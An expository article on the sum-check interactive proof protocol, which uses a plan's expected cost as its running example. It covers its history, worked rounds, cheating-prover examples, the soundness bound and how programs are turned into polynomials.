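# The sum-check protocol: checking an expected value over more cases than anyone could examine

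## What would it mean to check an average over more cases than anyone could examine?

The sum-check protocol is a method from theoretical computer science for checking a claimed total. A powerful but untrusted party states the sum of some function over a list of inputs far too long to go through. A second party, with very little computing power, asks the first a short series of questions and then accepts or rejects the figure. The first party can always get a correct figure accepted, but the second party rejects a wrong one with probability very close to 1, whatever answers the first party gives. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan laid the groundwork in December 1989, while working on a question about the limits of proof.

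The expected cost of a plan is one of many practical quantities that are totals of this kind. Suppose someone claims that a plan's expected cost is X, and the cost depends on 60 yes/no uncertainties, such as whether a supplier delivers late or a permit comes through. Call each possible combination of the 60 outcomes a scenario. There are 2^60 scenarios, about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer that priced a billion scenarios a second would need about 36.5 years to price them all. A large data center could cut that to a tolerable time, but each further uncertainty doubles the work, and with 100 uncertainties the single computer would need about 40 trillion years.

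### Expected cost as a sum

The expected cost is a weighted sum. Write a scenario as a string x of 60 zeros and ones, one digit for each uncertainty. Then

expected cost = Σ Pr(x) · C(x), summed over all 2^60 strings x,

where Pr(x) is the probability of the scenario and C(x) is what the plan costs if it happens.

With two uncertainties, the whole sum fits on one line. Suppose the supplier is late with probability 0.2 and the authorities refuse the permit with probability 0.1, independently of each other. The plan costs 100 if neither happens, 150 if only the supplier is late, 300 if only the permit is refused, and 400 if both happen. The expected cost is 0.72 × 100 + 0.18 × 150 + 0.08 × 300 + 0.02 × 400 = 131.

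A probability is a sum of the same form, with C(x) equal to 1 in the scenarios where the event happens and 0 elsewhere. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give the example of a network whose parts each fail with probability 1/2. The probability that a route survives between two given points is the number of failure patterns that leave a route open, divided by 2^n, where n is the number of parts that can fail.

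Computer scientists usually study such counts through logical formulas. For example, the formula "(a or b) and not c" is true for 3 of the 8 settings of its variables, because c has to be false and at least one of a and b has to be true. #SAT (the # reads "sharp" or "number") is the problem of counting the settings that make a given formula true. That count is again a sum over all strings of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each setting that makes the formula true and a 0 for each that doesn't.

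Expected costs also reduce to counts, at least when the probabilities are fractions and the costs are whole numbers. In the two-factor plan, we can replace the supplier's 0.2 with ten equally likely tickets, two of them marked "late", and the permit's 0.1 with ten tickets, one of them marked "refused". This gives 100 pairs of tickets. If we count the whole numbers from 1 up to the cost for each pair, the total is 13,100, and dividing by 100 gives the expected cost of 131. Anyone can quickly test whether a given pair of tickets and a given number belong in the count, so the only difficulty is the number of candidates to test.

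Valiant (1979) named this family of problems #P in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*. In Arora and Barak's formulation, a function f belongs to #P if there is a fast test M such that, for any input w, f(w) is the number of strings y for which M(w, y) passes. "Fast" means that M runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The strings y may be longer than w, but their length also grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of w. #SAT is #P-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every function in #P.

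Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Valiant's example is a formula made of clauses that must all hold, each a list of alternatives. You can make the formula false by picking one clause and making every alternative in it fail, but counting *all* the settings that make it false is #P-complete. Nobody knows whether polynomial time is enough to compute the functions in #P, according to Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

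### Why a written proof does not seem to help

If the verifier can't compute the sum, perhaps the claimant could write out a proof of it. An ordinary proof is a text that a reader checks line by line, without asking its author any questions. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof of this kind that can be checked in polynomial time.

Some claims about a plan fit this pattern well. A critic who says the plan can cost 400 only has to name a scenario in which it does. The planner's claim about the average is harder to check. Suppose the planner lists 40 costly scenarios and says the plan costs nothing in all the others. The 40 are quick to check, but the average also depends on the others costing nothing, and the list is no evidence of that. If all 60 uncertainties have even odds, one overlooked scenario hardly matters, because its probability is about 1 in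 10^18. But the planner might have overlooked 10^17 of them, with a combined probability of nearly 9%.

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, describe the same asymmetry with the problem of coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. Showing such a coloring proves that one exists, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every network that has none. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*, uses the example of routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. A route is easy to show, but again there is no known way to give a short proof whenever none exists.

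A short proof can sometimes show that no solution exists. Babai illustrates this with a fable in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, his 1990 account of events he took part in. King Arthur orders his magician Merlin to marry off 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple likes each other. Merlin sees at once that none of the 150! (a number with 263 digits) possible pairings works, and he draws a diagram of each one with its flaw marked. Arthur won't look at them. Then Merlin finds a set of 79 knights who between them care for only 78 ladies, and Arthur can check that in minutes. Arthur next orders him to seat the knights at the Round Table so that neighbors do not fight. Again there is no solution, but this time Merlin has no such obstacle to show him, and he ends up imprisoned in a cave.

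A plan with enough structure may, like the marriages, have a short written proof of absence. Most theorists believe that such proofs do not exist in the general case, though Lund and colleagues present this only as a belief. Claims about counts are at least as hard to prove, because "this formula has no solutions" means the same as "the count is 0". MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) introduce the protocol as a way to prove a statement for which no short classical proof is known.

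### Proof by questioning

In the mid-1980s two groups of researchers changed what counted as a proof. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, whose first version dates from 1985, let the reader of a proof toss coins and exchange messages with the prover. László Babai independently arrived at a similar idea, the "Arthur-Merlin game", and developed it with Shlomo Moran. A paper from each group shared the 1993 Gödel Prize in theoretical computer science.

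The party that makes the claim is the prover. The definition puts no limit on its computing power and gives no assurance of its honesty. The other party, the verifier, has only polynomial time and a source of random numbers. They exchange messages, after which the verifier accepts or rejects. The exchange is an interactive proof if it has two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules gets it accepted.
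- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does.

The soundness error is the largest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. Lund and colleagues' general definition requires the verifier to accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. Repetition quickly reduces the error. If true claims always pass, the verifier can run the exchange 20 times with fresh random numbers and accept only if every run succeeds, which brings an error of 1/3 below one in three billion.

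Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with the claim that no square leaves the remainder 3 when divided by 7. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so the claim is true. To test it, the verifier secretly picks a number z that is not a multiple of 7 and tosses a coin. It sends the prover the remainder of z² on heads and that of 3z² on tails, and the prover has to say how the coin landed. Because the claim is true, the first kind of message is always the remainder of a square and the second kind never is, so a prover with enough computing power answers correctly every time. The same claim about the remainder 2 would be false, because 3² leaves the remainder 2. Both kinds of message would then look exactly alike, and the prover could only guess. The probability of guessing correctly thirty times in a row is about one in a billion. The verifier could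 do the arithmetic for 7 alone, but the method becomes useful with numbers hundreds of digits long that nobody knows how to factor.

The verifier does not need to know how the prover works or what its goals are. It has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses, as Goldwasser and colleagues put it. The drawback is that the exchange convinces only the verifier. Thaler (2023) observes in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that a transcript proves little to an outsider, who can't tell whether the prover knew the questions beforehand. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier has no secrets to keep, but it must send each random number, called a challenge, only after the prover has committed to a message.

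### Arithmetic modulo a prime

The protocol does its arithmetic in a finite field, which here means the numbers 0 to p−1 for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by p. In Thaler's example with p = 17, 2 × 3² + 4 is 22, which becomes 5. Dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse. With p = 5, the inverse of 3 is 2, because 3 × 2 = 6 leaves remainder 1, so 4/3 is 4 × 2 = 8, which becomes 3.

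Working with remainders modulo a prime p keeps the numbers short and gives the verifier a finite set from which to draw random challenges. Different totals still have different remainders, provided that p exceeds every possible total. For example, a formula with 60 variables has at most 2^60 solutions, so the prime p = 2^61 − 1 is large enough.

The protocol rests on one algebraic fact. A polynomial in one variable is an expression such as 4x³ + x + 2, and its degree is the highest power that occurs in it, here 3. *Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points.*

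The proof uses the difference h between the two polynomials. It is not the zero polynomial, its degree is at most d, and it is 0 exactly where the two polynomials agree. If h(r) = 0, then h(x) equals h(x) − h(r), which is a sum of terms of the form c(x^k − r^k). Each term is a multiple of x − r, so h(x) = (x − r) · q(x) for some polynomial q whose degree is one lower. If h is also 0 at another point s, then (s − r) · q(s) = 0, and since s − r is not 0, q(s) = 0. Every other zero of h is therefore a zero of q, and the same step applies to q. Each step accounts for one zero and lowers the degree by one, so after at most d steps only a nonzero constant is left, which has no zeros.

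The division by s − r requires the modulus to be prime. Modulo 6, which is not prime, the polynomial x² − x has degree 2 but is 0 at four points: 0, 1, 3 and 4. Modulo 7 the fact holds. For instance, x² and 3x + 5 agree at 1 and 2 and differ at the other five points.

This fact means that two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at a random point with probability at most d/p, so when p is enormous, checking a single random point is very likely to tell them apart. Thaler illustrates this with two people who want to know whether their long files are identical. Each treats the characters of their file as the coefficients of a polynomial. One sends the other just two numbers, a random point and the value of their polynomial there, and the other checks whether their own polynomial has the same value. For files of a million characters and p = 2^61 − 1, the chance of missing a difference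 is below one in two trillion, even if the files differ in a single character. The sum-check protocol turns a claim about an exponentially long sum into a series of claims about short polynomials, and tests each one at a random point.

### From the permanent to IP = PSPACE

For several years theorists thought interactive proofs were only slightly more powerful than written ones. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an artificial setting, with a black box that answers certain questions instantly, in which claims of absence do not in general have interactive proofs. Most proof techniques work equally well with or without such a black box, so the result suggested that interactive proofs for these claims would be hard to find in the ordinary setting, if they existed at all.

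On November 27, 1989, Nisan emailed a few colleagues a proof that went the other way, though it needed several provers who could not communicate with each other. It concerned the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers. You take every way of choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the entries in each choice, and add up the products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Valiant had shown that computing the permanent is #P-complete, even when all the entries are 0 or 1, so a way to check permanents would also let you check every count in #P.

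Fortnow (2009), in *Breaking Walls*, recalls working with Lund, then a student, and Karloff to get rid of the extra provers. At one point Lund came in to ask why his protocol for the permanent didn't work, when in fact it did. Babai dates the result to December 11 and the email announcing it to December 13; the journal version appeared in 1992. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, soon found that they didn't need the permanent. They rewrote logical formulas as polynomials and checked the number of solutions directly, which is the form closest to the sum-check protocol that textbooks now teach.

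Shamir went further in less than two weeks. On December 26 he sent an email with the subject line "IP=PSPACE". IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. His paper *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990) proves that the two classes are the same. PSPACE contains all the counting problems above, as well as the problem of deciding whether statements that alternate many times between "for all" and "there exists" are true.

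## How does the protocol work, and why is a false total caught?

Suppose a prover has stated a total over all 2^n scenarios. The verifier could ask for it in two parts, one for the scenarios where the first uncertain event happens and one for those where it doesn't. If the total is wrong, at least one of the parts is wrong. The verifier can't follow up both, because the number of parts would double with every split. It could instead choose one part by coin toss, ask the prover to split that, and repeat until one scenario remains, whose value it can compute itself. But a dishonest prover can put the whole error into one part at every split, so the verifier would have to pick the wrong part n times in a row to expose the lie. With 60 uncertain events, the chance of that is 1 in 2^60.

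The sum-check protocol keeps the splitting but replaces the coin toss with the choice of a random point. The prover sends a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the two parts. The verifier then continues from the polynomial's value at a random point, which is usually neither 0 nor 1. A low-degree polynomial that is wrong at 0 or 1 is also wrong at almost every other point, so the verifier almost always continues from a wrong value. Lund and colleagues introduced this step for the permanent, to turn claims about a polynomial's values at two given points into one claim about its value at a new point.

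### The rounds

Both parties start with the same prime p and the same polynomial g in n variables, whose degree in each variable is at most d. All arithmetic is modulo p. The prover claims that

H = Σ g(x1, x2, …, xn), summed over all 2^n settings of the variables to 0 or 1.

The exchange has one round for each variable. In round 1, the prover leaves the first variable open, writes X for it, and adds up g over all settings of the others:

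s1(X) = Σ g(X, x2, …, xn), summed over the 2^(n−1) settings of x2, …, xn.

This is a polynomial in X with degree at most d, so it is short no matter how many terms were summed to produce it. The prover sends its coefficients. The verifier checks that the degree is at most d and that s1(0) + s1(1) = H. Then it draws a challenge r1 at random from the numbers 0 to p−1 and sends it to the prover.

The prover now has a new claim to defend, namely that s1(r1) is the sum of g(r1, x2, …, xn) over all settings of x2, …, xn. This is a claim of the same kind as the original one, with one variable fewer. Every later round i treats its claim in the same way:

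1. The prover sends s_i(X), the sum of g(r1, …, r_(i−1), X, x_(i+1), …, xn) over all settings of the variables after x_i.
2. The verifier checks the degree of s_i and checks that s_i(0) + s_i(1) equals s_(i−1)(r_(i−1)), the value left over from the round before.
3. The verifier draws a new random challenge r_i.

After round n, no variables are left to sum over. The remaining claim is that s_n(r_n) = g(r1, …, rn). The verifier computes g at that one point and accepts if the two values are equal.

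If H is correct and the prover follows these rules, every check succeeds, whatever the challenges are. The first check passes because s1(0) and s1(1) add up to H. The next passes because s1(r1) is the true value of the sum that round 2 starts from, and so on to the end.

### A plan with three risks

Consider a plan with three independent risks, whose probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The plan costs 10 if nothing goes wrong. The first risk adds 20. The second and third are harmless on their own but add 30 if both happen, and another 40 if the first happens as well. With x1, x2 and x3 equal to 1 for the risks that happen and 0 for the others,

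cost = 10 + 20x1 + 30x2x3 + 40x1x2x3.

Each scenario's cost has to be weighted by its probability. The expression 3 − 2x1 is 3 when x1 is 0 and 1 when x1 is 1, which is four times the probability in each case. The same goes for 3 − 2x3. The second risk has even odds, so it needs no factor of its own. Multiplying these together gives weights that are 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 times the true probabilities, and the polynomial for the protocol is

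g = (3 − 2x1)(3 − 2x3)(10 + 20x1 + 30x2x3 + 40x1x2x3).

Its eight terms are:

| x1, x2, x3 | 32 × probability | Cost | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

They add up to H = 640, so the expected cost is 640/32 = 20. We can add eight numbers without a protocol, but the protocol's steps are the same for 2^60 numbers. Let p be 1009.

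*Round 1.* The prover sums g over the four settings of x2 and x3 and gets s1(X) = 330 + 380X − 400X². s1(0) is 330, the sum of the first four rows of the table, and s1(1) is 310, the sum of the last four. The verifier checks that 330 + 310 = 640. It then draws the challenge 5 and computes s1(5) = −7,770, which is 302 modulo 1009.

In round 2, with x1 fixed at 5, the prover sums over x3 and sends s2(X) = 956 + 408X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 956 and 355, which add up to 1,311, or 302 modulo 1009, as required. The verifier draws 3, and s2(3) is 162.

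*Round 3.* With x1 = 5 and x2 = 3, there is nothing left to sum over, so the prover sends g(5, 3, X) as s3(X) = 717 + 167X + 579X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 717 and 454, which sum to 162 modulo 1009. The verifier draws 7, and s3(7) is 996.

For the final check, the verifier puts 5, 3 and 7 into the formula for g. The weights are 3 − 10 = −7 and 3 − 14 = −11, and the cost is 10 + 100 + 630 + 4,200 = 4,940. The product of the two weights and the cost is 380,380, which is 996 modulo 1009. The numbers match, so the verifier accepts the expected cost of 20.

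The point (5, 3, 7) doesn't correspond to any scenario, because each risk either happens (1) or doesn't (0). The verifier can still compute g there from its formula, and the value doesn't need to mean anything. The verifier does need a formula, because a price list for the eight scenarios would not by itself determine the value at (5, 3, 7).

The prime 1009 keeps the arithmetic short, but it is too small for this job. A verifier that knows only that the plan never costs more than 100 must allow for totals up to 3,200, so it needs a prime larger than that. The exchange above would support a total of 1,649, or an expected cost of about 51.5, just as well as a total of 640.

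### What the exchange costs

A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, so the prover sends at most d + 1 numbers in each of the n rounds. It can leave one out. The software that a16z crypto describes in *The Sum-check Protocol* omits s_i(1), because the verifier can compute it by subtracting s_i(0) from the value it expects. The verifier sends one number back per round.

For a plan with 60 risks and degree 2 in each variable, the protocol takes 60 rounds, and the prover sends 180 numbers. Their length depends on the prime. If all the probabilities are multiples of 1/4 and the cost never exceeds a million, the scaled total is at most 4^60 × 10^6, which has 140 binary digits. A prime with 150 binary digits is safely larger, and with it the whole exchange takes less than 5 kilobytes.

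The verifier's own work is also small. In each round, it checks a degree-2 polynomial with a few additions and evaluates it at the challenge with two multiplications, so 60 rounds take about 120 multiplications. It then evaluates g once. According to a tutorial published by ZKProof (2020), the verifier's running time is proportional to the number of variables, n, plus the time to evaluate g at a single point. Adding up the terms directly would take 2^n evaluations of g.

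The single evaluation may well be the most expensive part, and it is the only step where the verifier uses g itself. As Katz notes in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*, the verifier can complete all the rounds knowing only bounds on g's degrees, and at the end it needs only g's value at one random point. Until then, it only checks that the prover's messages are consistent with each other.

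The prover does far more work than the verifier, since it must account for all 2^n scenarios. Even so, the protocol has become a standard tool. Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, argues that the fastest current systems for proving that a computation was carried out correctly owe their speed to it.

### A prover that claims 19

Suppose the prover wants the plan to look cheaper and claims an expected cost of 19, which means a total of 608. It can't send the correct polynomial, 330 + 380X − 400X², because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 640 and the verifier would reject at once. So it lowers the middle coefficient by 32 and sends 330 + 348X − 400X². The values at 0 and 1 are now 330 and 278, which add up to 608. The verifier can't tell that 278 should have been 310.

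Then the challenge 5 arrives. At 5 the prover's polynomial has the value 142, while the honest polynomial has the value 302. In round 2, the prover has to defend the claim that the remaining sum is 142, and this is false. It can go on in the same way, adjusting one coefficient per round to make the sums come out:

| Round | Honest polynomial | Polynomial sent | Challenge | True value | Value to defend |
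|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 + 380X − 400X² | 330 + 348X − 400X² | 5 | 302 | 142 |
| 2 | 956 + 408X | 956 + 248X | 3 | 162 | 691 |
| 3 | 717 + 167X + 579X² | 717 + 696X + 579X² | 7 | 996 | 663 |

The verifier sees only what the prover sends, and all of it is consistent. The second polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the required 142, and the third's add up to the required 691. All three rounds pass. But the third polynomial's value at 7 is 663, and when the verifier computes g(5, 3, 7), which should be equal to it, it gets 996 and rejects the claimed total.

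The prover could have escaped detection if the challenge in round 1 had been 0. The polynomial it sent in that round differs from the honest one by −32X, which is 0 only when X is 0. With a challenge of 0, the two polynomials would have had the same value, so the claim in round 2 would have been true and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The same holds in the other two rounds, so this particular cheat succeeds only if at least one of the three challenges is 0, which has a probability of just under 3/1009.

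A prover can cheat somewhat more effectively by sending 306 + 400X − 404X², which also gives a sum of 608 and agrees with the honest polynomial at both 2 and 3. If the first-round challenge is either of those values, the prover can get away with the false total. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* has a similar example, in which the honest message is X², the false one is 2X, and they agree at 0 and 2. Lowering the honest polynomial's constant term by 16 would also give 608, but the two polynomials would then differ by 16 everywhere, so no challenge would help the prover.

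The protocol treats mistakes the same way as lies. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011), in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, point out that even a well-meaning computing service can return wrong results because of faulty software, disk failures or memory errors.

The verifier may reject even a correct total if the prover makes a mistake partway through. In an example from MIT's notes, g is x1 + x2 and the arithmetic is modulo 7. The prover correctly gives the total as 4, gets the first round right, and receives the challenge 5. In the second round it sends 4X when it should send 5 + X. The values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as the verifier expects. But the next challenge is 3, where 4X equals 5 and g(5, 3) is 1, so the verifier rejects. A rejection therefore shows only that the prover failed to defend its total, which may still be right.

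### Why no strategy does much better

The cheats above are only examples, and a prover with unlimited computing power might think of others. The following theorem covers all of them: *if the claimed total is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most nd/p, whatever the prover does.*

The proof tracks whether the claim the prover must currently defend is true. The first claim is the stated total, which is false.

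Suppose any round i begins with a false claim, and let t_i be the polynomial that an honest prover would send in that round, given the challenges so far. By definition, t_i(0) + t_i(1) is the true value of the sum, which differs from the claimed value. Sending t_i would therefore fail the verifier's check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial s_i to pass.

These are two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, so they agree on at most d points. The verifier draws r_i after the prover has sent s_i, and each of the p possible challenges is equally likely. The probability that r_i is one of those points is therefore at most d/p.

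If the challenge is any other number, then s_i(r_i) differs from t_i(r_i). The prover must now claim that the next round's sum equals s_i(r_i), but its true value is t_i(r_i). So the next round also begins with a false claim, and the same argument applies to it.

The prover can avoid being caught only if, in at least one of the n rounds, the challenge lands on a point of agreement. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which here is at most n × d/p. If no challenge lands on such a point, the prover ends the last round claiming a false value for g(r1, …, rn), and the verifier computes the true value and rejects.

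The prover may know exactly which challenges would save it, but it can't influence which number the verifier draws.

Katz makes the bound slightly sharper by replacing nd with the sum of g's degrees in the n variables, since the prover has fewer points of agreement in rounds where the degree is lower. In the three-risk plan, x1 and x3 each appear both in their own weight and in the cost, so g has degree 2 in each. Its degree in x2 is 1, so the bound is (2 + 1 + 2)/1009 = 5/1009, or about 1 in 202.

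The bound of 5/1009, about 0.00496, is almost exactly the best cheating prover's chance of escaping detection. A prover that arranges for two points of agreement in round 1, one in round 2 and two in round 3 escapes with probability 1 − (1007/1009)² × (1008/1009), which is about 0.00495.

One chance in 202 is too high for most purposes, but a larger prime lowers it. Cormode and colleagues used p = 2^61 − 1 in a working implementation. With that prime, the bound for the same plan is 5/(2^61 − 1), or about 1 in 460 quadrillion. For a sum over 60 variables with degree 2 in each, the bound is 120/(2^61 − 1), or about 1 in 19 quadrillion.

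Choosing a larger prime also works better than repeating the exchange. Numbers modulo 2^61 − 1 are about six times as long as numbers modulo 1009, so one run with the large prime takes roughly as much communication as six runs with the small one. The single run reduces the error to about 2.2 × 10^−18, compared with about 1.5 × 10^−14 for six independent runs, and the verifier has to evaluate g only once.

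The check on the degree may look like a formality, but the proof collapses without it. Modulo 1009, X^1008 equals 1 for every X except 0. A prover that was free to send polynomials of any degree could support the total of 608 with

298 + 380X − 400X² + 32X^1008.

This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 298 and 310, which add up to 608. It agrees with the correct polynomial at every point except 0, so the prover would avoid detection with probability 1008/1009. The verifier can enforce the degree limit by accepting no more than three coefficients.

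The argument is short enough to check by hand, but Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger also checked it by computer. They were worried by past errors in published security analyses of related protocols. Their paper, *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), proves the bound in Isabelle/HOL, a system in which a small, well-tested program checks every logical step.

Their formal proof had to cover details that textbook versions skip. For example, setting x to 0 in the polynomial xy also removes y, so a round can remove more than one variable. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) builds on this work and lists several later machine-checked proofs for larger protocols that use sum-check.

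### Why the challenges must be unpredictable

If the prover knew a challenge before committing to a polynomial, it could choose a false polynomial that agrees with the honest one at that point.

Suppose the prover in the three-risk plan knows that the first challenge will be 5. It takes the honest polynomial 330 + 380X − 400X² and subtracts (X − 4)(X − 5). This expression is 20 at X = 0 and 12 at X = 1, so the total drops by 32, from 640 to 608. At X = 5 it is 0, so nothing changes there. The polynomial that the prover sends is

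310 + 389X − 401X²,

and at the challenge 5 its value is 302, the true one. From then on the prover is defending a true claim. It answers rounds 2 and 3 honestly, the final check comes out right, and the verifier accepts an expected cost of 19.

The prover could defend any other total in the same way. If it subtracts k times (X − 4)(X − 5), the expected cost appears to drop by k. With k = 19, the prover sends −50 + 551X − 419X², which gives an expected cost of 1 and still equals 302 at X = 5. All the verifier's checks would succeed, and its own evaluation of g would confirm the result.

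A prover that can predict even one challenge can usually get a false total accepted. If it can foresee only the last one, it can carry its false claim through the earlier rounds, as in the table above, and correct it at the end. So the verifier must not reuse challenges from an earlier run, even to check a different plan. It also should not draw them from too small a set. If all its challenges came from 16 numbers that the prover knew, the prover could place its points of agreement among them and would escape detection with probability 1 − (14/16)² × (15/16), or about 28%. The bounds assume, as Kim states explicitly, that the verifier draws its challenges uniformly from the whole field and independently of one another.

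Drawing a uniform number modulo p from coin tosses takes a little care. If p = 1009, ten tosses give a number from 0 to 1023, and taking the remainder modulo p would make the numbers 0 to 14 twice as likely as the rest. Lund and colleagues have the verifier discard any number that is p or larger and toss again, which happens about 1.5% of the time in this example.

Many practical systems have no live verifier and instead compute the challenges by hashing the prover's messages. A small programming error can then put the steps in the wrong order. OtterSec reported in *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) that six such systems let a prover compute challenges before it had fixed some of the values it was claiming, so it could get false statements accepted. The developers have since corrected all six.

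## How is a plan's expected cost turned into a polynomial?

The cost of the three-risk plan was easy to write as a polynomial. Most cost models are harder to convert because they are spreadsheets or programs with conditions such as "if the supplier is late and the contract has no grace period, pay the penalty". To use the protocol, the verifier needs a polynomial that matches the program whenever every variable is 0 or 1. The verifier must also be able to evaluate that polynomial at other points, such as (5, 3, 7). Rewriting a program as such a polynomial is called arithmetization.

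### Conditions and amounts

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Three replacements are enough for any logical formula:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a and b" becomes ab.
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab.

The rule for "or" subtracts ab because a + b would be 2 when both are true.

Take the formula "(a or b) and not c", which is true for 3 of its 8 settings. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it becomes the polynomial (a + b − ab)(1 − c). If a and b are true and c is false, the polynomial equals (1 + 1 − 1)(1 − 0) = 1, which matches the formula. For its final check, the verifier needs the polynomial's value at a point whose coordinates can be numbers other than 0 and 1. At (5, 3, 7), for example, the value is (5 + 3 − 15)(1 − 7) = 42. Georgetown University's lecture replaces one operation at a time, so evaluating the polynomial at any point takes about as many steps as the formula has operations.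 The polynomial's degree is at most the length of the formula.

Each amount of money is multiplied by the polynomial for the condition that triggers it. A penalty of 400 that applies when "(a or b) and not c" holds becomes 400(a + b − ab)(1 − c). A rule of the form "if t, pay A, otherwise pay B" becomes tA + (1 − t)B. The plan's total cost is the sum of these polynomials.

### Probabilities

If a risk x has probability q, its weight is qx + (1 − q)(1 − x). This equals q when x is 1 and 1 − q when x is 0. For q = 1/4 it simplifies to (3 − 2x)/4, which gives the factors 3 − 2x1 and 3 − 2x3 in the three-risk plan. When the risks are independent, the probability of a scenario is the product of the weights. For sixty risks, a product of sixty short factors therefore gives the probability of each of the 2^60 scenarios.

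Risks often depend on each other, and a Bayesian network models these dependencies. For each factor, it lists the few other factors it directly depends on and gives a table of its probabilities for every combination of those factors' values. No factor may depend on itself through a chain of others. The probability of a scenario is the product of one entry from each table, and each table becomes a small polynomial.

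Suppose the second risk in the three-risk plan becomes likelier when the first one happens. Its probability is 7/8 in that case and 3/8 otherwise, so overall it still has even odds. In eighths, the table has four entries: 5 if neither risk happens, 3 if only the second does, 1 if only the first does, and 7 if both do. The polynomial

5 − 4x1 − 2x2 + 8x1x2

takes exactly these values. Multiplying it by the weights 3 − 2x1 and 3 − 2x3 and by the cost gives a polynomial whose eight values add up to 2,680. The scale is now 4 × 8 × 4 = 128, so the expected cost is 2,680/128, or about 20.94. Each risk is exactly as likely as before, but the expensive combination of all three has become more common, and the expected cost has risen from 20.

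The dependence also raises the polynomial's degree. The variable x1 now occurs in its own weight, in the table for the second risk, and in the cost, so the verifier has to allow degree 3 in x1. In general, each table that refers to a factor can add 1 to the degree in that factor's variable. The tables stay small only if each factor depends directly on few others, since a factor that depends directly on 30 others would need a table with about a billion rows.

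A quantity with more than two possible values needs several variables. A delay of 0 to 7 weeks needs three variables, a, b and c, and the delay is 4a + 2b + c weeks. If each week costs 5,000, the cost is 5,000(4a + 2b + c). A further penalty for delays of six weeks or more is multiplied by ab, because a and b are both 1 only when the delay is 6 or 7 weeks.

The probabilities of the eight delays need not follow any pattern. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) uses "key polynomials", each of which is 1 at a single setting of the variables and 0 at all the others. The key polynomial for five weeks is a(1 − b)c. The weight is the sum of the eight key polynomials, each multiplied by the probability of its delay. A list of 1,024 prices becomes a polynomial in ten variables in the same way, and the verifier can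 evaluate it in a few thousand steps.

### Whole numbers and the size of the prime

The protocol works with whole numbers modulo a prime, so the parties count money in cents and multiply each probability table by a common denominator. At the end they divide the total by the product of these denominators.

Suppose there are 60 independent factors, with probabilities given to a tenth of a percent. Scaling each weight by 1,000 scales the total by 1,000^60 = 10^180. If the plan never costs more than 10 million dollars, or 10^9 cents, the scaled total is at most 10^189. That number has 628 binary digits, so a prime with 630 is large enough. Each number in the exchange then takes 79 bytes, and 60 rounds at degree 2 take less than 20 kilobytes.

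If some scenarios earn money, the total may be negative, and modulo p a total of −5 equals p − 5. To tell them apart, the parties can choose a prime p more than twice the largest possible total gain or loss and read remainders above p/2 as negative numbers.

Probabilities such as 1/3 can be written exactly, because the denominator can be 3. Irrational numbers have to be rounded, and how far the rounding errors can spread is a separate question.

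### Expected cost as a single value

For every function on strings of zeros and ones, exactly one polynomial has the same values on those strings and raises no variable to a power above 1. This polynomial is called the function's multilinear extension. Without the limit on powers, more than one polynomial would fit. For example, x and x² agree at 0 and 1 but differ at 5.

One such polynomial always exists, because we can multiply each value by its key polynomial and add up the results. If there were two different ones, their difference would have no squared variables and would be 0 at every string of zeros and ones. We can pick a term of the difference with as few variables as possible, set those variables to 1, and set the rest to 0. Every other term contains a variable set to 0, so it is 0. The difference then equals the coefficient of the chosen term, which isn't 0. This contradiction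 shows that there is only one such polynomial.

The multilinear extension has a remarkable property: *if the risks are independent, the expected cost is the value of the cost's multilinear extension at the vector of probabilities.*

For the three-risk plan, the cost 10 + 20x1 + 30x2x3 + 40x1x2x3 contains no squares, so it is its own multilinear extension. The probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Putting them in place of x1, x2 and x3 gives

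10 + 5 + 3.75 + 1.25 = 20,

which is the expected cost, without any sum over scenarios.

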